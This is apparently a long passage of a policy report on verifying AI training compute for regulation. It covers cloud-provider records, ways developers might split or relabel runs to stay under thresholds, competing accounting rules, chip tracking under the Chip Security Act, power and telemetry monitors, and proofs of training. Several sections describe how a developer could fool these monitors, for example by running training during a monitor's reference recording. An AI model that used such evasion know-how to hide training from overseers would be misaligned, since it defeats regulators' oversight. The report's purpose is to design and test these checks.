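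The provider also has to monitor every customer with enough chips for a run above the relevant threshold. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The figure falls to about 38,000 if the same calculation uses NVIDIA's peak speed for the 16-bit format. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would then need only about 3,800, so a provider that monitored only customers with tens of thousands of chips would miss many of the runs above that threshold.

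Customers can also divide the work among providers, as money launderers split a large payment into several small ones to stay under their bank's reporting limit. A developer could rent 4,000 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for about a month each. At 40% utilisation, each provider would see 4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold of 10^25, while the model received 1.2 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues suggest looking at the rate of computation as well as the total. Anyone with 4,000 H100s could reach the threshold in 73 days, so each provider could flag the customer even though it left after a month. That would also flag many customers who never planned such a run, and the providers would have to share information to tell which customers had split one.

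Moving a training run from one provider to another is the part of training most like a shipment. The developer has to copy the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, from one company's cluster to another's, and providers already meter data going in and out. An auditor could search the providers' records, which the developer did not write, for a checkpoint-sized transfer out of one cluster followed by a similar transfer into the next. However, transfers of training data can be the same size, and a developer could send the checkpoint in pieces.

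### When the provider and the developer are one firm

All of this assumes that the cloud company is independent of the developer, which is least likely for the biggest training runs. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most advanced AI research happened at the largest computing companies or in partnership with them. Google built data centres for its own models, while OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. In such cases, they write, there are "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both companies profit from faster progress. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on its own cluster, so no outside provider could report the run.

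They would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing power, so that a developer could not avoid these duties by calling its use internal. This would produce more records, but the developer would still write them. Their other proposals address the conflict of interest more directly. Governments could license providers and withdraw the licence for false reports, require a degree of separation between provider and customer, or use competition law to limit the closest partnerships. A licence would work like the authorisation of an excise warehouse, which the owner can lose for confirming a false delivery.

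Another obstacle for the EU is that most of the data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore expect that the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or rely on partners such as the United States. They also consider a voluntary scheme, in which a developer asks its provider for usage records and submits them as proof. The scheme would benefit honest developers, but dishonest ones would presumably not take part. If most developers did, however, the Commission would know which ones had not, and could use its power to request information from those developers first.

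### Landlords, electricity suppliers and employees

A developer that owns its chips may still rent the building. The landlord knows how much space and power the tenant uses and may see equipment arriving, but doesn't know which jobs the chips run, so landlords are more useful for finding clusters than for checking training runs. Heim and colleagues note that EU energy rules already require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their installed power, energy use and data traffic. Scher and Thiergart give a figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. At that rate, 500 kilowatts is enough for about 400 chips, so an EU site that could train a large model should be well above the limit. If the developer owns the site, however, it files this report itself, so the report doesn't come from a second party.

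Electricity suppliers have a clearer interest in accuracy, because they lose money if their meters read too low. At the same power per chip, the 16,384 chips in the false record would draw about 20 megawatts, and the 58 days of training that the record leaves out would use roughly 27 gigawatt-hours. If the developer said that the cluster was idle or under repair on those days, the electricity bill would contradict the claim. But the bill, like a cloud provider's invoice, would not show which model the chips were working on. A developer with its own generators has no outside supplier for that part of its power, and several tenants may share one meter.

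Employees can know what a job was for, which none of these companies can. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to people who report breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels for anonymous reports from staff at developers and cloud companies, and leave it to the authorities to decide whether the directive protects those staff well enough.

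The risk to a dishonest developer depends heavily on how many people have to know about the fraud. If each of *n* people reports it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With an illustrative *p* of 5%, that chance is 79% for thirty people and 23% for five. Training a large model takes many engineers, but most of them have no reason to see what the company files with the regulator, and the few who prepare the filing may not know which jobs someone removed from the records. Many employees also own shares in the company, which may discourage them from reporting fraud. Employees do not routinely report each event as a warehouse reports each arrival, so an auditor cannot treat their silence as a second report.

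## Identity: what counts as one training run?

Even an honest second reporter, such as a cloud provider, usually cannot tell how many of a customer's chip-hours went into one model. A shipping container keeps one number from Milan to Zaragoza, but every job on a cluster gets its own number, and the job uses up the compute as it runs, so there is no arrival to report. A training run is a group of jobs, and someone has to decide which jobs belong to it. A developer can lower a model's total by moving jobs out of the group, without changing any start time or chip count. If the rules for grouping jobs are vague, the developer may be able to do this without lying.

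The closest thing to a container number is the chain of checkpoints. Each job loads one saved copy of the model and writes another, so an auditor who knew which checkpoints every job loaded and saved could work out how the jobs are related. Slurm has no standard field for these checkpoints, although the training program's own log may list them. Even with this information, the auditor would need an accounting rule to decide which jobs to count.

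### Three accounting rules

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, under which a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the widest rule. The first of its seven principles is to count everything technical that a developer spends on the project. It would exempt open resources obtained free from others and work done only to reduce risks to society. The remaining principles allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and call for regular updates to the rules.

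### Restarts and abandoned branches

Suppose a job crashes at step 10,400 and the last checkpoint was at step 10,000. The next job restarts from that checkpoint, so the log shows 400 steps twice. A hardware-based estimate includes both attempts because the chips ran for both, while an estimate from the final token count includes only one. Casper and colleagues would count both. Neither the Commission nor Erben and colleagues mention lost steps, but a developer could reasonably leave out the first attempt because it did not affect the final model.

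A branch begins when two jobs load the same checkpoint and train it in different ways. The developer later keeps the better version and drops the other. The log can show the fork, but not which branch the developer will release, because the developer hasn't decided yet. Erben and colleagues would not count dropped branches, which they compare to earlier research that helps the field in general. The Commission also exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. Casper and colleagues object that training several versions and choosing the best is an integral part of making the model. Their objection is strongest when the branches are large, since a developer that trains five full-size versions and releases one has used the compute from all five to select it.

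Developers sometimes combine branches by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues would then count the shared part once and add each branch's own training. For two branches of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, trained from a shared base of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer drops one branch instead, the total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the chips did the same training and averaging takes very little compute.

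### Fine-tuning another company's model

Many companies download a finished model and train it further. Their logs begin with a checkpoint that none of their own jobs produced, and the compute used to train that checkpoint is recorded, if at all, by another company.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model, more than the EU threshold for a complete model, without meeting the test. The guidelines set fallback thresholds for when the second company cannot know or estimate the original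 model's training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose a much lower cutoff. They find that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore recommend that American regulators count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of that compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. They made the proposal for the executive order that has since been revoked, but the percentage could apply to any compute threshold.

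Casper and colleagues would leave the compute behind a freely downloaded model out of the count, partly because the model's history is often impossible to establish. They suggest an exception for models the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and resume training it with the count reset to zero.

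### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The log records the student's training and, if the teacher ran on the same cluster, the jobs that produced its outputs. But the teacher's training may have finished a year earlier under another project's name.

Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct development costs were below $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of training R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek distilled to improve V3. The case is more complicated than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's base model, so adding the full totals for both would count the base model twice.

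Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's training in a distilled model's compute, whereas the Commission explicitly leaves it out. Erben and colleagues count only the compute the teacher uses to produce outputs for the student. Including the teacher's training means the same work can be counted more than once. If a teacher took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the developer distils it into five students, the students' totals together include 20 × 10^24 FLOP for the teacher's training. An auditor would therefore need two sets of accounts. One would assign each chip-hour to a single job and have to balance, while the other would add up all the compute that contributed to each model and could include the same compute under several models.

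Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust for the compute that distillation saves, which they estimate at up to tenfold. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25. They acknowledge that current estimates of the savings come from experiments designed for other purposes. The adjusted figure may help indicate what the student can do, but an auditor could not confirm it from any log.

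Synthetic data is training material that a model generated. The jobs that produce it can look much like jobs that answer users' questions, and they may run months before training begins. The European Commission counts the compute these jobs use toward the training total. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But none of it counts if the data is publicly accessible, so a developer could lower its total by publishing the dataset.

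Erben and colleagues would exclude reusable synthetic data entirely, because other models could be trained on it. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the AI Act, whose recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

### Reinforcement learning and continuous training

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scheduler may show this as one long job in which the same chips alternate between generating attempts and training on them.

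Counting only the compute used to train on data, and not the compute used to generate it, can miss nearly all of a training run's compute. Erben and colleagues examine AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's system for the board game Go, which learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it, so generation took roughly 540 times as much compute. They count both as training compute because the moves depended on the model's skill at the time and would have been much less useful for training another model.

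This also affects the comparison between the two estimates of a run. The formula 6 × P × D includes the compute for training on tokens but not the compute for generating them. An honest developer that used a lot of reinforcement learning would therefore appear to have very low utilisation. To correct for this, the auditor needs a separate count of generated tokens, each of which takes about two operations per parameter.

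Some developers keep training a model after release, so there may be no final job. Erben and colleagues warn that this makes the idea of a separate training run increasingly ambiguous. The Commission starts counting compute at the large pre-training run and treats all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Under this rule, a model that has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at release and 3 × 10^23 more every month would cross the EU threshold in the seventh month, even if no single job was large enough to attract attention.

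A developer might try to reset the count by declaring a new model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the earlier training still counts if the new model starts from the old one's parameters. Erben and colleagues are more lenient when a developer combines several existing models into a new one. By default they would count only the largest, so ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would contribute 10^25 instead of 10^26. They concede that developers could use this to hide compute and that regulators might have to change the rule.

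### The same jobs under each rule

The figures below are invented to show how much the three rules' results can differ even when every job record is accurate. The rules do not mention lost steps, so the "No" entries for them are an interpretation.

| Work | 10^24 FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the released branch | 6.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
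| Steps lost in crashes | 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Abandoned branch | 1.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Private, reusable synthetic data | 1.2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 4.0 | No | No | Yes |
| Teacher's outputs for this student | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning updates | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generation during reinforcement learning | 1.4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
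| Safety tests | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| Total | 16.1 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 15.9 |

The model is just above the EU threshold under the Commission's rule, below it under Erben and colleagues' rule, and well above it under Casper and colleagues' rule. An auditor who received only the total under one rule could not work out the total under another. Yet in its guidelines, the Commission asks for little more than the total in a notification. Developers give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how they reached it.

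The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would help more than any particular definition of a training run. It would list each activity, its compute and the reason for any exemption, so a regulator could recalculate the total if the rules changed. Their separate cost threshold would provide another check, because developers can spend more money to use less compute. For example, they can pay people to write training data, which uses no compute, instead of generating it by machine, which is cheaper but uses a lot.

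Itemising creates paperwork, and Erben and colleagues would exempt developers from tracking minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute. If those operations are also left out of the count, a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be reported as 9.7 × 10^24. Their proposal would also let the regulator require developers to count specific techniques, but the regulator would first have to know about them.

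### Work divided to stay below a threshold

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect runs that a developer has divided among accounts or cloud providers. It considers work split in sequence, split in parallel, or disguised as something other than training.

Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. It also assumes that those providers record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic, verify who their customers are, and share information about large jobs with one another or a regulator. Finally, it assumes that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that sharing these data across countries would be politically difficult.

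The method first checks each job's total operations, operations per second and traffic between servers against limits. It classes a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only some as potential training. The limit on total operations is well below the legal threshold, at 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26, so that the method can detect parts of a run. The method then combines a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total operations or operations per second are too high, someone inspects the customer.

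Seferis and Fist conclude that this would detect all three practices, unless a model's parts can train almost independently before the developer combines them. Splitting a run in sequence does not change its total compute, and they argue that disguising a run can add activity but never remove the activity training needs. Parts trained in parallel normally have to exchange large updates. Experiments they cite cut this communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers.

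Seferis and Fist argue for these results but did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. Their claim about disguises also looks too strong, since Heim and colleagues found that customers can partly change a cluster's power and traffic patterns, though doing so slows the work somewhat. False alarms could also be a serious problem. Seferis and Fist want a speed limit low enough that a frontier run would take at least three years. For a run at the EU threshold, that limit is about 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 270 H100s exceed it, and many ordinary customers rent more than that.

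The method also starts with a customer's identity, so it depends on providers recognising when two accounts belong to the same developer. It has no outside data on developers that own their chips.

### Chips as freight

Chips, unlike training runs, do travel. A chip can carry a serial number from the factory to the scrapyard, and all five logistics rules apply to it with hardly any change:

| Rule | Applied to chips |
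|---|---|
| Pairing | Every serial number that leaves a seller later arrives at a buyer |
| One place | One serial number cannot be in Dublin and Singapore at the same time |
| Order and travel time | A chip cannot answer a signal sooner than the signal can reach it and return |
| Quantity | Chips delivered, minus chips resold or scrapped, equal the chips on site |
| Deadline | A missing delivery report or location check prompts an enquiry |

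A registry lists the serial numbers, and custody records show who held each chip and when. If a seller reports sending 5,000 chips to Dublin and the data centre reports receiving 4,992, an auditor can identify the eight missing chips. As with the untaxed vodka, the seller and the data centre could still collude if both profit from sending the chips somewhere illegal.

Location checks cover the long periods between deliveries. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it should be able to sign. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which limits how far away the chip can be:

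maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

A reply within six milliseconds puts the chip at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only if someone has copied the chip's signing key to another machine. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers of such checks have demonstrated them on H100s.

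### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States does not require location checks, but Congress is close to voting on them as a way to stop chip smuggling to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would originally have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covers. A revision two months later, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), offered a choice of methods, including periodic on-site inventories, signals to a trusted server, and certificates in which a US-based company confirms that it can account for all its chips. The certificates are self-reporting again, although the company must show that it keeps secure control of the chips.

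Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which extends the deadline to one year. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections can be announced in advance, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, notes that the bill does not require kill switches or other mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation.

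The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

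Other companies already offer the technology. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* proposes adapting existing location software to chips. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that the bill is backed by firms that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments and would presumably profit from it.

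Newsroom America lists the Act as one of three chip bills that Congress may attach to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills. Lawmakers had not yet released the final text.

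### Where a chip is and what it computed

Even if the Act passes, it would supply only part of a registry for auditing AI developers. The committee's text covers chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so it would include an American chip in Dublin but not one that stays in Texas.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from another continent. Representative Huizenga (2026) seems to recognise this in the amendment he submitted in June, which would have officials find ways to verify whether a chip has been illegally "diverted or accessed".

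The larger difficulty is that chips don't move while they compute, so tracking their location doesn't show what they are used for. Suppose a registry correctly places 16,384 H100s in one building for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, they could train a single model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, or they could instead only answer users' questions for the whole period. The delivery reports and location checks would be the same in both cases.

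## Content: was the work what the log says it was?

A shipment of fireworks declared as toys can pass every check on arrivals and departures, so someone has to open the container to find out what is in it.

### Opened containers

Port authorities open some containers. The World Shipping Council, a trade group for shipping lines, collects their inspection results in a series that goes back to 2011. In 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in 11.39% of the shipments they examined, up slightly from 11% in 2023. ICHCA's *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes* gives the number of containers inspected as 77,688, across seven countries, so about 8,850 had deficiencies.

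Not all of those had false paperwork. The count includes dangerous goods that the shipper misdescribed or never mentioned, but also bad packing and mistakes in documents, so the rate of false descriptions must be lower than 11.39%. The inspections concern dangerous goods and marine pollutants, and inspectors probably choose containers they suspect. The Maritime Executive's *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* (2025) applies the rate to an estimated 250 million containers a year to get 27.5 million with possible problems. That assumes the unopened containers are like the opened ones, which seems unlikely because most of them presumably carry ordinary goods.

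An auditor of training compute can't inspect a finished job in the same way. The goods are still in the container when it arrives, but a finished job leaves only the log and whatever inputs, outputs and checkpoints the developer kept. A developer could log a training job as answering users' questions, or file one model's training under another model's name. It could also describe reinforcement learning as safety tests, which none of the three accounting rules in the previous section would count.

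An auditor can check the log against the work by measuring the chips while they run. Alternatively, the developer can tie its records to the calculation closely enough that someone can test part of the calculation later.

### Readings from the chip

Training puts a different load on a chip than inference, the use of a finished model to produce answers. Only training has a backward pass, which uses energy however the job is labelled in the log.

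*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a chip's routine readings are enough to recognise training. NVIDIA's management software reports nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use, without slowing the chip. Rahman and Tajdari recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. The runs were training, inference or work unrelated to AI, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They then fitted a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among hundreds of simple decision trees.

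When operators made no attempt to disguise their work, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. A classifier fitted to one kind of data-centre chip was more than 90% accurate on another, but one fitted to a consumer graphics card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips.

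These readings are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the server. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can collect the readings itself. If the developer owns them, its own software passes the readings to the auditor, and could switch them off or replace them with invented ones. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that, for such a developer, their results assume special hardware that prevents both. Without that hardware, the readings are another log that the developer writes. They also compared one desktop computer's reported power draw with readings from a smart plug, which does not depend on the computer's software. An auditor would want a similarly independent check in a data centre.

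### A probe on the power cable

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that bypasses the developer's software. A probe clamped around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 measured the current for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, trained or ran a small language model with 168 million parameters, or did work unrelated to AI. The method assumes that the auditor owns the probe and the developer can't touch it.

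The method needs no examples of forbidden training. It learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, in four steps:

1. The auditor records the chip doing each kind of declared work, cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of the current in each.
2. An algorithm called an isolation forest learns from these windows. It gives any later window a score, which is higher the more easily random divisions of the data separate that window from the rest.
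3. The auditor scores a separate recording of declared work and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that 5% of those windows lie above it.
4. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, and an alarm begins when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

Kimpson's method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five different ways. That figure comes from recordings made while the method was in development, so it may be somewhat too high. A separate test day provides better evidence: the method detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

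The monitor also raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It answered prompts for just 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms in that time, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour, at 95% confidence. Even at one false alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,860 false alarms an hour from Meta's 16,384-chip cluster if every chip had its own probe. They could wait until many neighbouring chips raised an alarm together, which a large training run should cause, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

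An alarm means that the chip is doing undeclared work, which may or may not be training. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. It also flagged training in which the program discarded every update, so an alarm doesn't show that anyone produced a model. Kimpson compares alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which start an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. A missing arrival report in customs transit also starts an investigation.

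The margin between permitted and prohibited work was thin. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, and everything else between 0.66 and 0.71. The two ranges overlapped only in the first window of each run of one type of declared work. The recordings have to include every type of declared work. When Kimpson left out the reading of prompts, the monitor flagged every window of it. Kimpson recorded three types (idling, reading prompts and generating answers), but a commercial cluster would have many more.

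### When the reference recording is wrong

The method uses recordings of declared work as its reference, and the auditor has to make those recordings on the developer's chips while the developer controls what the chips do.

Some errors in the reference are easy to notice. When the reference left out idle time entirely, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which any auditor would investigate.

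In another test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that the algorithm learned from but kept it in the recordings that set the threshold. Idle windows then looked so unusual that they raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. An auditor would have seen no alarms, just as if the developer were honest and the monitor worked.

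A dishonest developer could cause a similar failure deliberately by running training while the auditor makes the reference recording. Because the threshold is the 95th percentile, it falls among the training scores once training makes up about 5% of the windows. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones made the monitor miss one of the hidden runs entirely.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the auditor witness the recording and spread it over several sessions. A reference from about four minutes of one session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The auditor should also run known training occasionally to check that the alarm goes off. This would expose the accidental failure with idle time, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of undisguised training. It would help less against deliberate corruption, because the monitor with the 18 added windows still flagged more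 than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hidden run. Kimpson suggests using test jobs that closely resemble the work a developer might hide. But the auditor then has to guess what that work looks like, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Classifiers from elsewhere and meters for whole sites

An auditor could avoid recording on the developer's chips by fitting a classifier to examples from other machines. Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses recordings of current from seventeen open models and twenty-five workloads unrelated to AI. According to Kimpson, its classifier was 97% accurate on model families that were not in the data used to fit it. But when Kimpson applied two published versions of the classifier to the new recordings, one labeled all prompt reading as training, and the other completely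 missed one of the hidden runs. An auditor could not have predicted either result from how the classifiers were made.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) addresses the problem of scale by using a power meter instead of a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange updates in step, so their combined power draw has a regular rhythm. The detector looks for that rhythm in workloads declared as inference. Over a long run, it caught most disguised training within a day, which would be early enough to matter in a run of two to four months. However, the power data were simulated, and a real site may have cooling equipment, other tenants and faults that a simulation leaves out.

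None of these experiments shows that an auditor could tell one model's training from another's. A developer could declare that a cluster is training a small model but train a large one there, and the current might look normal.

### Fingerprints and reruns

To find out which model a job trained, someone has to check the calculation itself. This is possible because each training step updates the model produced by the step before, and should always give the same result from the same model, data, program and random numbers.

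The developer first has to lock its records so that it can't change them once it knows what the auditor will check. It does this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same one. The developer can therefore commit to the file by handing over the fingerprint, without showing the file itself.

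For a very large file, the developer can split the data into pieces, fingerprint each one, and then fingerprint those fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last fingerprint is its root. To show that a piece belonged to the file, the developer reveals that piece and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. A file of *n* pieces requires about log₂ *n* neighbouring fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion pieces.

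The auditor can then check a declared run by recomputation:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the starting model, the data in order of use, the program and its settings.
2. During training, it commits to the model after every step.
3. The auditor chooses a step at random.
4. The developer provides the model and data for that step, and the auditor checks them against the commitments.
5. Someone reruns the step and compares the result with the next commitment.

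If a fraction *f* of the steps are false and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of steps were false, checking 299 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. At 16 million tokens per step, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 975,000 steps, so 300 checks would cover 0.03% of the run. The original cluster could repeat those steps in about 35 minutes. Inspectors in the seven countries opened a similar share of the world's containers, but a sample of training steps is more informative because one false step casts doubt on the record of the whole run, while one misdeclared container is weak evidence about the others.

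Random checks are much worse at catching missing steps. Take the earlier false set of books, in which the developer claims only a quarter of the tokens it used. If it removes the other three quarters as one continuous block, about 244,000 steps remain, and all are genuine except the one where the record jumps from the model before the block to the model after it. A random sample of 300 steps would include that step only about 0.12% of the time. The auditor would need a count of the steps from some other source, or a way to check all of them.

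Even an honest rerun may not match the original results. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the common 32-bit format, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same training step can give slightly different results.

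Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require settings that fix the order. They put the slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with seven billion parameters on eight H100s. Larger models often need an additional way of dividing each layer among chips, and the existing settings then cut the bandwidth for exchanging results by 64% to 89%. They propose writing new software to avoid this loss. Chips also occasionally make mistakes without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling these faults apart from cheating as an open problem. A failed rerun would therefore be a reason to repeat the test before accusing anyone.

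Storage limits how far back the auditor can look. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer keep the model from each of the last 100 steps, which at Meta's average pace is less than twelve minutes of training. Keeping the model from every step would take about 790 petabytes. The alternative is to keep occasional checkpoints and replay training from the nearest one, which makes each check slower and requires the developer to save everything else that affected the result.

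Developers are also likely to object to showing an auditor their models and data, which are among their most valuable secrets.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training step, the statement could be that the developer has a model with one particular fingerprint and a batch of data with another, and that training the model on that batch produces a model with a third fingerprint. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the model or the data.

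The design from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combines such proofs with commitments and reruns:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a single fingerprint that covers the dataset, the starting model and a private description of what happens in each step.
2. The auditor picks random pieces of the dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
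3. During training, the chips fingerprint six intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device on the network, ideally one that the auditor owns, fingerprints the messages between servers.
4. The auditor challenges the developer on a particular step, naming one set of results and a random selection of numbers within it.
5. The developer reloads the saved model, reruns the step on its own chips and passes the requested numbers to a proof program.
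6. The program checks that the numbers match the earlier fingerprints and that the arithmetic is correct. It then produces a proof, which the auditor can verify.

The design saves most of its computation in the last step, where the program checks selected results instead of repeating the whole calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest checking 4,605 numbers per challenge. If at least 1% of the results are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only one result in a million is wrong, the check will miss it more than 99% of the time. That should matter little for auditing compute, since a developer could hardly hide a different training run by changing one result in a million.

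Earlier systems had to convert a model's arithmetic into another form before proving it, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This design would check the chips' own 16-bit and 32-bit operations, including the rounding.

The network device provides a second report. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that without one, a developer could invent a consistent set of fingerprints for calculations that never took place. The device should also help with missing steps, because it would record traffic from the block that the developer removed. But it records only the messages between servers, not those among the chips inside each server. No standard method yet exists for matching the messages to the calculations that produced them, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the central engineering problem.

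The same design could enforce a compute limit. The private description fixes the number of operations in a step, so each proof can carry a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

If the developer committed beforehand to a maximum for total compute, no valid proof exists for a step that would take the total above it. A step in a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B takes about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP, so with a maximum of 10^25 FLOP, the developer could prove at most about 257,000 steps. The auditor would also need evidence that the starting model was untrained, because the total leaves out any compute used before the first step.

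### What the training design would cost and cover

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B:

| Part of the design | Share of training cost |
|---|---|
| Making calculations repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Fingerprinting intermediate results | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| Storing the model from recent steps | Less than 0.1% |

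On a training budget of $100 million, that is $2 million to $10 million. Producing the proofs would cost a further fraction of a percent. These are projections from small tests and calculations, because nobody has trained a large model this way. An earlier estimate, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times the cost of the training. Most of the difference comes from checking only samples of the work.

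In June 2026 they estimated that a deployable proof of concept would take 36 months, which points to mid-2029. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. The schedule depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems. They consider the riskiest to be zero-knowledge proofs of backpropagation, the calculation in the backward pass, and write that nobody has demonstrated one for a model with at least a million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their survey of earlier work, which includes a system for training models with tens of millions of parameters. They may mean proofs of the arithmetic that chips actually use, which the earlier systems did not attempt. They say that a fundamental obstacle to these proofs would force them to rethink the protocol.

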